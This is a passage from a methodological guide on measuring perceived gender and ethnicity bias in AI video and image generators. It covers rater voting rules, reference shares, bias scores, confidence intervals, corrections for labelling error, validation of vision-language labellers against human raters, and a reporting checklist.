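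If abstentions don't count as votes, the ten MCC videos are labeled male and the five FCC videos are labeled female. Only two thirds of these 15 new labels are male, so the male share falls. The six MFC videos are still tied.

Counting only unanimous videos raises the male share because raters agreed less often about the women. This rule removes 14 of the 64 videos with a male majority (22%) and five of the 15 with a female majority (33%).

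Counting individual votes gives a lower male share mainly because it includes the unresolved videos. Those 21 videos received 16 "male" and 11 "female" answers, or 59% male. The outvoted answers in the other videos have a smaller effect. Without the unresolved videos, 79.6% of the votes for a gender would be "male".

Apart from the 64%, these figures are close together, but the differences are large enough to change the direction of the bias. Women held 20.1% of software developer jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the labour statistics that Sun and colleagues used. The generator therefore shows too few women under two rules (19.0% and 16.7%) and too many under two others (21.3% and 22.5%), so researchers who choose the rule after seeing the votes can choose which bias they report.

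### Equal shares or the workforce

The choice of reference share can matter even more. In the Sora study, raters saw more than 27 men in 30 videos for doctors, software developers and engineers alike. If each set had exactly two women, or 6.7%, the gaps would be:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Gap to the workforce | Gap to equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 36.7% | 30 points | 43 points |
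| Software developer | 20.1% | 13 points | 43 points |
| Engineer | 14.5% | 8 points | 43 points |

With equal shares as the reference, Sora is equally biased for all three jobs. With labour statistics, it is almost four times as far off for doctors as for engineers. Both results are valid, because comparing with equal shares measures how strongly the generator links a job with men, while comparing with labour statistics tests whether it exaggerates an existing imbalance. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, a 2024 survey, also describes the comparison with labour statistics as a test of amplification.

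Cai and colleagues use equal shares as the baseline in VideoBiasEval, their framework for measuring bias in video generators. They call this a diagnostic benchmark and don't claim that men and women do everything equally often. Equal shares are also the practical choice because the framework's prompts describe activities such as baking cookies, for which no workforce figure exists. For occupations, reporting comparisons with both equal shares and labour statistics takes little extra work. The labour comparison needs to specify a country as well as a year, because a generator with users around the world has no single workforce to match.

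Comparing images with a reference share also requires a margin that allows for chance. Naik and Nushi found that only eight of 43 occupations in DALL-E 2's images came within five percentage points of the American share of women. They used 50 images per occupation, so even a generator that matched the American shares would often miss by more than five points. If the true share were 50% for every occupation, about half of the occupations would land within the margin, and more would if the shares were closer to 0% or 100%. Eight is far fewer, so chance alone does not explain the mismatch.

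Correlation with labour statistics is a poor substitute for this comparison. The correlation was 0.84 for DALL-E 2, because jobs with more women in reality also had more women in the images. A generator could have an equally high correlation even if it turned every 60% majority into a 95% majority.

### The scores in VideoBiasEval

Cai and colleagues turn their labels into three scores. The gender score is:

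gender score = (men − women) ÷ (men + women)

The score is 1 if everyone is a man, −1 if everyone is a woman and 0 if the numbers are equal. It equals twice the male share minus 1, so it contains the same information. The software developers score (64 − 15) ÷ 79, or 0.62. A score of 0.5, which sounds moderate, means there are three men for every woman.

Averaging this score across activities can hide bias. If a generator showed only women baking and only men fishing, the scores would be −1 and 1, and the average would be 0. Researchers should therefore report the score for each activity or the average distance from zero.

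The ethnicity deviation compares each group's share with an equal split:

ethnicity deviation = group's share of people with an identified ethnicity − 1 ÷ number of groups

VideoBiasEval lists seven groups, so an equal share is 14.3%. A group that never appears scores −0.143, and a group that accounts for everyone scores 0.857.

The third score, Simpson's diversity index, is 1 minus the sum of each group's squared share. It is the probability that two people picked at random, with replacement, belong to different groups. If 90% of the people look White and 10% look Black, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. It would also be 0.18 if the percentages were reversed, so the group shares should be reported with the index.

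All three scores include only people with an identified category. If 40 of 100 figures had no identifiable ethnicity and 54 of the other 60 looked White, the deviation for White people would be 0.757, the same as if all 100 had been identified and 90 looked White. Reports should therefore also give the number of unidentified people alongside the scores.

The published ethnicity deviations also show how a reference share can shift unnoticed. Cai and colleagues further trained a video generator with HPSv2.1, a model that scores pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. The deviation for White people fell from 0.641 to 0.429, which they describe as better balance. If the reference share is one seventh, no group can score below −0.143, but the same table lists −0.238 for Black people before the training and −0.429 for Middle Eastern people after it.

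The numbers fit if the reference was 1 divided by the number of groups that appeared. Four groups appeared before the training and two afterwards, so the reference would have risen from 25% to 50%. Adding the reference back to each score gives a White share of 89.0% before and 92.9% after, or 374 and 390 of 420 videos. In that case, White people became more dominant, and the score improved because two groups had disappeared. With a fixed reference of one seventh, the deviation would have risen from 0.748 to 0.786. The diversity index, which doesn't use a reference share, fell from 0.143 to 0.098.

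The same shift seems to explain another puzzling result in the paper. T2V-Turbo-V1, a further-trained version of the generator VideoCrafter-2, has a lower deviation for White people than the original (0.638 against 0.691) but also less diversity. Cai and colleagues suggest a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping variety. But the implied White shares are 373 and 374 of 420 videos, so there was hardly any reduction in bias that could account for the loss of variety.

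### Sampling error

Even with the rule and the reference fixed, a new set of videos from the same generator would give a different share. For a share *p* from *n* videos, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the generator's underlying tendency:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 27 men in 30 videos, the 95% confidence interval for the share of men runs from about 74% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 79% to 101%. A share can't exceed 100%, which is one reason to avoid this formula for small sets and for shares near 0% or 100%.

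For two women in 30 videos, the Wilson interval is 2% to 21%. All three Sora results are therefore clearly below an equal share of women and men, but only the result for doctors is clearly below women's share of the workforce.

The 81.0% for the invented developers has an interval of 71% to 88%, which includes the workforce figure of 79.9% men. The rules gave different directions for the bias, but 100 videos are too few to detect a difference this small.

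That interval leaves out the uncertainty about the 21 unresolved figures. As with the COCO photographs, the male share could be anywhere from 64%, if all of them are counted as women, to 85%, if all are counted as men. Taking the lower end of the Wilson interval for 64 in 100 and the upper end for 85 in 100 gives a cautious overall range of 54% to 91%, with men outnumbering women throughout.

The Wilson formula also assumes that the videos are independent. Thirty videos of one prompt, each from a different random starting point, roughly meet that assumption if the claim is only about that prompt. They are not independent evidence about how a generator depicts doctors in general, because they all share one wording. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion prompts that differed only in calling the subject "an individual", "a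 human being", "one person" or "a person", and the gender shares differed markedly between prompts.

Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number of videos = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of videos per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between videos of the same prompt. If 100 videos come from ten prompts and *ρ* is 0.3, they provide as much information as about 27 independent videos. A hundred prompts with one video each would provide as much as 100 independent videos and take raters no longer to label. Researchers cannot estimate *ρ* from a single prompt.

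Researchers with enough prompts can instead calculate the interval by resampling, as long as they draw whole prompts with all their videos. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method for pairs of peer reviews. Pairs about the same paper are related, so it draws 82 whole papers at a time and repeats this 10,000 times. With only five prompts per occupation, such an interval would be unreliable, so showing the five results separately is better.

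Cai and colleagues also account for the grouping in their significance tests. They compared generators verb by verb, which gave 42 pairs, instead of treating thousands of videos as independent. Training on human preferences raised the average gender score from 0.758 to 0.831 for VideoCrafter-2 (p = 0.009). For ModelScope, the score rose from 0.481 to 0.529, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). They write that this training appears to increase the imbalance in both generators, but only the VideoCrafter-2 result supports that well.

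### Correcting for labelling error

More videos don't help if the labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose 20% of the figures are women, and a labeller recognises 90% of the women but also labels 5% of the men as women. The measured share of women is 18% + 4% = 22%. The two rates involved are the labeller's sensitivity (the 90%) and specificity (the 95% of men whom it does not label as women). The Rogan-Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for disease screening, recovers the original share:

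corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 ÷ 0.85, or 20%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below a certain point and too low when it is above it. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel at the point where a third of the figures are women. Biased generators often show far fewer women than that, so ordinary labelling errors will tend to make them look less biased.

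Teo and colleagues measured how much labelling errors affect the measured gender share for image generators. They had crowdworkers label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators and compared these labels with those from automated labellers. One automated labeller was about 97% accurate on gender, but its estimate of the gender share was still off by 4.98% of that share, which would be about three percentage points for a share of 60%. This can happen because accuracy averages over both genders. If a labeller recognises 99% of men but 95% of women, a set with equal numbers will seem to contain 48% women. Correcting for each gender's error rate reduced the error in the estimated share to 0.62%.

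Teo and colleagues also point out that the reported fairness gains of some published methods are 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the measurement error. This is a reason for caution, but the gains may still be real. If the labeller makes the same mistakes before and after a change to the generator, much of the error cancels out when the two results are compared.

The correction needs a true label to define an error, and a generated person has none. Teo and colleagues use the crowdworkers' labels as an approximation of the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and then treat the human answer as correct. For perceived gender and race, researchers can choose between several definitions:

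| What counts as an error | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| A rater presses a button by mistake | Show the same video to the same rater twice |
| Three raters choose a different label from the one most viewers would choose | Send a random sample of the videos to a much larger panel |
| An automated labeller differs from the majority vote | Have raters label a random sample of its videos |

The second definition treats raters who disagree with the majority as mistaken, so it doesn't suit every study. Researchers who want to know how an audience perceives the videos should use the individual votes and correct only for slips.

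Error rates are estimates too, and the interval has to include their uncertainty. If *θ* is the corrected share, *p* the measured share from *n* videos, and researchers estimated the sensitivity *s* from *a* women and the specificity *t* from *b* men, then approximately:

variance of *θ* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *θ*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*b*] ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)²

If the error rates in the earlier example with 1,000 videos came from a check of 50 women and 100 men, the corrected share of women would be 20%, give or take 5.4 percentage points. Treating the error rates as exact would give a margin of only 3.0 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the men, because when 80% of the figures are men, even a small change in the rate at which raters mislabel them has a large effect. Checking more men would therefore help more than checking more women. Lee and colleagues also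 adjust the interval for small samples and give a procedure for dividing the check between the two groups.

The correction fails for very rare groups. If the labeller wrongly labels 5% of men as women and the measured share of women is 3%, the formula gives −2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, which is sensible as long as the report mentions it. No correction can reveal how many generated people look Middle Eastern if the labeller never uses that category. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an automated checker flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and the formula could not recover any of them.

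### When a comparison between two generators holds

Suppose the developers in the earlier example came from generator A, and another team labels 100 videos of software developers from generator B, finding 76 men, 20 women and four unresolved figures. If both teams drop the unresolved videos, A has a slightly higher share of men, at 81.0% against 79.2%. If they keep them in the total, B has a much higher share, at 76% against 64%.

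The ranking depends on the rule because the possible ranges overlap. A's male share lies between 64% and 85%, depending on who the unresolved figures are, and B's lies between 76% and 80%. If a generator C produced 95 men, three women and two unresolved figures, its range would be 95% to 97%, and it would be more male than A under any rule for counting the unresolved figures.

The difference between A and B is also small compared with the sampling error. It is 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it would mean little even if every rule gave the same result.

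Labelling errors distort a comparison of two generators less if the error rates are the same for both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, shows that equal error rates multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the rates from the earlier example, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 17 points in the same direction.

Unequal error rates can reverse which of two generators appears to show more women. Suppose 30% of the people from the first generator are women, but raters label only 80% of them as women, perhaps because the faces are blurry. In the second generator's images, 27% of the people are women, and raters label 95% of them correctly. If raters also label 2% of the men as women in both sets, the measured shares of women are 25.4% for the first generator and 27.1% for the second.

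Applying one correction to both generators can make this worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with an AI judge that graded two language models' answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. The judge's raw grades made it appear 12.7 points less accurate, and a shared correction increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge had been much worse at grading the better model's answers. Researchers should therefore estimate error rates separately for each generator.

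A study of video generators shows both outcomes. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the generator Open-Sora processes prompts so that it would show more equal numbers of men and women. They also tested FairDiff, an older method that randomly adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt. They made 60 videos per occupation and had both an AI model and people label them. They excluded videos labelled "unknown" and counted videos with both genders once for each gender.

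Their score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the measured shares and a 50/50 split. It is 0 for equal shares and 0.216 if only one gender appears, but it doesn't show which gender is more common. Converting the published scores back into shares makes them easier to read:

| Videos | More common gender, automated labels | More common gender, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CEO, original Open-Sora | 94% | 100% |
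| CEO, FairT2V | 73% | 78% |
| Teacher, original Open-Sora | 62% | 63% |
| Teacher, FairT2V | 70% | 62% |
| Teacher, FairDiff | 76% | 56% |

FairT2V brought the videos of CEOs more than 20 points closer to equal shares according to both the automated and the human labels. For teachers, it made the imbalance worse according to the automated labels and very slightly better according to the human ones, where the difference was about one video in 60. The original videos of teachers were already fairly balanced, so there was little room for an improvement large enough to appear with both kinds of label.

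Before claiming that one generator is less biased than another, researchers should recalculate the comparison under at least one other reasonable rule. If the direction changes, they should report that the generators are too close to rank.

### A reporting checklist

Some of these items adapt Fiedler's checklist for AI judges. The examples describe the invented software developers.

| What to report | Example |
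|---|---|
| Generator, version, dates, prompts, and number of videos per prompt | One prompt, 100 videos, none replaced |
| Raters per video, answer options, and every combination of votes | Three raters; "male", "female" or "can't answer"; the table of votes above |
| The voting rule, and when the researchers chose it | Two of three answers must match, and abstentions count as votes; chosen before labelling |
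| The share with both of its numbers | 64 of 79 people with a gender label were men (81.0%) |
| The unresolved videos, by reason, and how far they could move the share | 15 "can't answer" and six with no consensus; 64% to 85% men |
| The share under a second rule | 77.5% of individual votes for a gender were "male" |
| The reference share, its source and the reason for using it | 50%, to measure the link between the job and men; 79.9% men in the 2024 US workforce, to test for exaggeration |
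| An interval, and which kinds of uncertainty it covers | 71% to 88%; covers new videos from this prompt, but not other wordings, other raters or the unresolved videos |
| The formula for any score, including the number of groups in the reference | Gender score 0.62, from (64 − 15) ÷ 79 |
| Any correction, what it counts as an error, and the size of the check behind it | None |
| For comparisons, the difference with its own interval, and whether it keeps its direction under a second rule | A is 1.8 points more male than B, give or take 12; the direction changes if unresolved videos stay in the total |
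| The conclusion that survives all of this | The prompt produces more men than women. The videos don't show whether it exaggerates the imbalance in the workforce. |

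## Checking automated labelling against human labels

Correcting a share for labelling errors requires checking the automated labeller against people. Most researchers who use one have it label every image or video and have raters label a sample. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about pictures) scored edited portraits for changes in the person's apparent race, gender and skin tone. Thirty raters then scored a sample of 1,000 portraits, with three raters for each. The model and the raters produced similar totals for changes in identity, but the model rated the edits as more successful than the raters did. Each question therefore needs its own check, even when the same model answers all of them.

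### Three models and 16 frames

For VideoBiasEval, Cai and colleagues made 13,440 videos, ten from each of 336 prompts with each of four generators. Three open vision-language models, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, labelled gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of every video. Each model's most common label across the frames became its label for the video, and a majority vote among the three models decided the final label. Cai and colleagues combined several models because individual models had given unstable labels or reported attributes that weren't there.

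Voting in two stages can produce a final label that differs from most of the frame labels. Suppose two models each label nine frames "man" and seven "woman", while the third labels all 16 "woman". The final label is "man", by two models to one, although 30 of the 48 frame labels are "woman". Publishing the frame counts would reveal such cases.

Cai and colleagues say they checked only a sample because of labour costs. At 20 seconds per video and $10 an hour, three raters could have labelled all 13,440 videos in a combined 224 hours for about $2,240 plus fees, so labelling the videos alone was affordable. But the project also labelled the pictures in two large datasets of human preferences, which contributed more than 43,000 pairs to the analysis, and automation makes more sense at that scale.

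### The check on 400 videos

Three researchers with experience in bias analysis checked 400 of the videos. On gender, their majority label matched the models' label for 99.0% of the videos, and on ethnicity for 83.3%. The correlations were 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. The percentages are easier to interpret, because ethnic groups have no natural order and a correlation depends on how researchers turn the labels into numbers.

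The 99.0% agreement is less impressive given that most of the people in these videos were labelled men. The gender score was 0.846, which corresponds to about 92% men, so a program that always answered "man" would have matched about that share of the labels. When Cai and colleagues kept only the videos on which people and models agreed, the score rose to 0.863. If they dropped only the four videos with a gender mismatch, the rise implies that the models had labelled all four "woman". People would then have disputed about four of the models' 31 "woman" labels, or 13%, and none of the "man" labels.

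Cai and colleagues attribute many of the mismatches on ethnicity to faces that appear for only a few frames, which people sometimes miss and the models detect. This is plausible for some videos, but it fits poorly with a majority vote over frames. If a face is visible in three of 16 frames, the models must still assign an ethnicity to the other 13, and those labels can easily outvote the three informative ones. If viewers watching at normal speed don't notice a face, it also contributes little to the ethnicity they perceive. Showing raters the sampled frames from the mismatched videos would test the explanation.

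A bigger weakness is that the researchers were checking whether each video showed the attribute in its prompt, so they may have accepted "East Asian" for a face they would otherwise have called Southeast Asian. Their agreement on ethnicity was unusually high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. Raters of the PHASE photographs, who chose freely from a list, reached 0.41. The pictures differed too, but confirming a named group is surely easier than choosing one.

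The check also seems to have used different videos from those used for the main result on ethnicity. The main result comes from prompts that mention only "a person", and the diversity index for those videos was between 0.03 and 0.13. In the check it was 0.745, so most of the 400 videos probably came from prompts that named an ethnicity. The check therefore covered more groups, but it doesn't show how well the models label people when the prompt doesn't name an ethnicity.

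Cai and colleagues argue that the mismatches don't distort their results, because the scores hardly changed when they kept only the videos where the labels matched. But that comparison can miss a large error. Suppose raters label the people in 100 videos as 80 White and 20 Latino, and the models label ten of the Latino people White. The White share is 90% by the models' labels and 89% (80 of 90) among the videos with matching labels, but 80% by the raters' labels. Calculating the score from the raters' labels for all 400 videos would have been a better test.

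### A high correlation with the wrong share

Naik and Nushi compared human raters' labels with those of a classifier trained on the FairFace photographs. In images of occupations, the correlation for gender was 1 for DALL-E 2 and 0.99 for Stable Diffusion. For the share of White people, it was 0.87 for DALL-E 2 and 0.89 for Stable Diffusion, and for the share of Black people, 0.99 and 0.98. In DALL-E 2's images of personality traits, the correlation was 0.99 for gender, 0.93 for the share of White people and 0.98 for the share of Black people.

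These correlations show that the classifier and the raters put occupations in much the same order. They don't show that the shares are right, as this invented example illustrates:

| Occupation | Women, according to raters | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| Librarian | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Doctor | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Engineer | 10% | 0% | 5% |

Labeller A's share of women is always ten percentage points below the raters' share, and labeller B finds only half of the women the raters find, yet both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the raters. Women hold 36.7% of American doctors' jobs. According to the raters, the generator shows a slightly higher share of female doctors than that, but according to either labeller it shows a lower one. Researchers should report the average difference between the labeller's and the raters' shares alongside the correlation,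 and the difference for each occupation if they compare occupations with labour statistics.

The raters and the classifier in Naik and Nushi's study were not fully independent, because the raters' example photographs came from the dataset used to train the classifier.

### Groups too rare to check

Naik and Nushi could calculate meaningful correlations only for White and Black people, because the generators showed too few people of other racial groups. If both the raters and the classifier find no Southeast Asian people in nearly all occupations, there is almost no variation to correlate. Even the 0.99 correlation for Black people depends heavily on a minority of occupations, since DALL-E 2's images showed no Black people in 72% of occupations.

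Naik and Nushi acknowledge that the check is inconclusive for the missing groups, but they also used the classifier alone on images from prompts that named a race. They report, for example, that 17% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher" showed White people and 21% showed Indian people. Those figures depend on distinctions that the comparison with raters did not test.

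Vision-language models are often bad at exactly these distinctions. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on FairFace photographs. With closely cropped faces, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL matched the gender label for 96% and 93% of people, but their results for race varied enormously:

| Label in FairFace | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 98.9% | 88.7% |
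| Black | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| White | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| Indian | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Latino | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.5% | 35.6% |

If a generator showed ten Latino people, Qwen2.5-VL would recognise about two of them as Latino, and a reader might conclude that the generator had left the group out. Recognition also depends on how the picture is cropped. When the picture included more of the background, LLaVA recognised 51.8% of the Latino people but only 62.0% of the White people.

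A check can cover rare groups if researchers choose the images for that purpose. *BiasIG* (2026) had ten trained annotators label 1,000 generated images spread across all its categories of race, sex and age. InternVL's labels matched theirs on sex for every image but on race for only 74.3%. After further training on FairFace, it matched them on race for 98.6%. People usually agree with each other less often than that (in PHASE, all three raters agreed on race for only about half of the people), so the images were probably much clearer than typical ones. I would not expect the same accuracy on less clear material, such as a video of a welder at work.

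### Accuracy depends on the mix of labels

Park and colleagues tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on their photographs, storyboards and comics. It matched the human label for 69.5% of the images from proprietary generators and 92.7% of those from open ones. The labels were "biased", "counter-biased" and "neutral" rather than gender or race, but the result shows a problem that affects any set of labels.

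People labelled 93.6% of the open generators' images "neutral", mostly because these generators followed the prompts badly. A program that always answered "neutral" would have matched slightly more of these labels than Gemini, which matched 92.7%. For the proprietary generators, the same program would have matched only about 39% of the labels, so Gemini's 69.5% there is a much better result than its 92.7% for the open generators. In a study of gender, the equivalent test compares the labeller's accuracy with that of always answering "man".

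Gemini did badly on some sets of images, even those from proprietary generators. It matched 53% of the human labels for GPT-Image-2's photographs from English prompts, 68% of which people had labelled "neutral". The instructions may have contributed, because they allowed "Cannot be determined" only if the image gave no visual clue at all. A model that follows this rule will give a definite answer based on a faint clue, even where a person might see nothing worth reporting. Park and colleagues judged the automated labels too inaccurate and based their main results on human labels.

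### When the labeller must choose and raters may abstain

The models in VideoBiasEval had to answer "man" or "woman" for every frame, while Sun and colleagues let the human raters of their Sora videos choose "Can't answer". The two methods should give similar results when a person's perceived gender is clear, but a model that can't opt out also has to assign a gender when it is unclear, as with a firefighter in a mask.

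Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what models do with such figures. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, and a person removed any picture with visible signs of gender. That left 60 per occupation. When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender. When they asked the models to guess "male or female", most answers were "male", even for many jobs that women dominate. Those three models are the ones that VideoBiasEval uses:

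| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male", Qwen2-VL | "Male", Qwen2.5-VL | "Male", InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 83% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 12% |

A majority vote among these models would not remove the error, because all three make it. For every 100 pictures of faceless hairdressers, the three models gave a total of 32 "female" answers. A "female" majority needs two of those answers for the same picture, so the vote would label at most 16 pictures "female" and at least 84 "male".

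The models gave similar answers for real photographs of construction workers and nurses, so the result isn't limited to generated pictures. However, VideoBiasEval worded its question differently, and most of its videos presumably show more of the person. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also didn't make a group of raters guess from the same pictures. People often assume that an unspecified person is male, so the experiment doesn't show that the models are worse than people who have to choose.

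A check against raters can miss this error completely. Suppose 100 videos of hairdressers include 20 figures whose gender nobody can see:

| Raters' majority label | Automated label "man" | Automated label "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 20 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 60 |
| Can't answer | 18 | 2 |

If the researchers compare only the 80 videos to which raters gave a gender, the automated labels match the raters' labels 100% of the time. Yet the share of women is 75% (60 out of 80) according to the raters' labels and 62% according to the automated labels. The error grows with the number of hidden figures, so it will be larger for welders than for librarians. The table above shows the problem because it lists the raters' abstentions in a separate row.

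### Models that may abstain

Letting the labeller abstain avoids forced guesses, but models differ greatly in how readily they do it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, generated images from prompts that left a stereotyped attribute open, such as the gender of a mover. They asked two models whether each image showed the stereotypical attribute, its opposite or neither:

| Answer | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.4 |
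|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attribute | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| Opposite attribute | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 42.0% | 59.6% |

The generator followed the stereotype in about half of the images according to one labelling model and in just over a third according to the other. But if researchers exclude the images labelled "neither", the stereotypical share is 91% with both models. Across the whole benchmark, including images from prompts that named the attribute, the models assigned opposite attributes to only 0.8% of images. In about 97% of their disagreements, one model assigned an attribute and the other labelled the image "neither".

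This agreement is encouraging for a study that reports both the resolved share and the abstentions. However, the benchmark tests perceived gender and race only indirectly. It covers 11 kinds of stereotype, and some entries under gender or race contrast other things, such as wealthy and homeless gentlemen. Dai and colleagues also selected prompts that tended to produce the stereotype. In the gender category, Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for 27% of the images and GPT-5.4 for 44%. In the larger of the two race categories, the figures were 52% and 67%.

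Dai and colleagues' human study can't show which model abstains more like a person, because its 12 volunteers rated how stereotypical each image was from 0 to 5 and could not abstain. Their average ratings correlated with those of two models, Qwen3-VL (0.76) and Gemma-4 (0.78). But both models gave a woman in a home office full of hunting trophies a 4 for the masculine stereotype, while the volunteers gave her 0.42 on average. The models apparently rated the trophies rather than the woman, and comparing the two models' ratings with each other would not have exposed the mistake.

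*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and models compare how strongly two generated images expressed a value. A majority of people chose "About the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while a majority of the three models chose it for only five. The models agreed with each other on 74% of comparisons and the people on 54%, so a researcher who measured only agreement within each group would have preferred the models. But the kappa between the human and model majority answers was just 0.15. The task differs from labelling gender, but here too models gave definite answers where people saw no clear difference.

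### Choosing the sample

Raters and the automated labeller should have the same answer options, including "can't answer", and neither should see the prompt. The researchers can then publish a table like the one for hairdressers, with every combination of human and automated labels.

Researchers need a random sample to estimate the overall error, but it will contain few people from rare groups. If 2% of the figures look Middle Eastern, a sample of 400 will include about eight. Adding every video that the labeller marked "Middle Eastern" shows how many of those labels raters accept, but it misses people who look Middle Eastern and were marked "White". Researchers can measure how often that happens by generating extra videos from prompts that name the group, mixing them with the others, and having raters label them without knowing which are which. The extra videos should count only towards the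 error rates, because including them in the measured share would make the generator look more diverse than it is.
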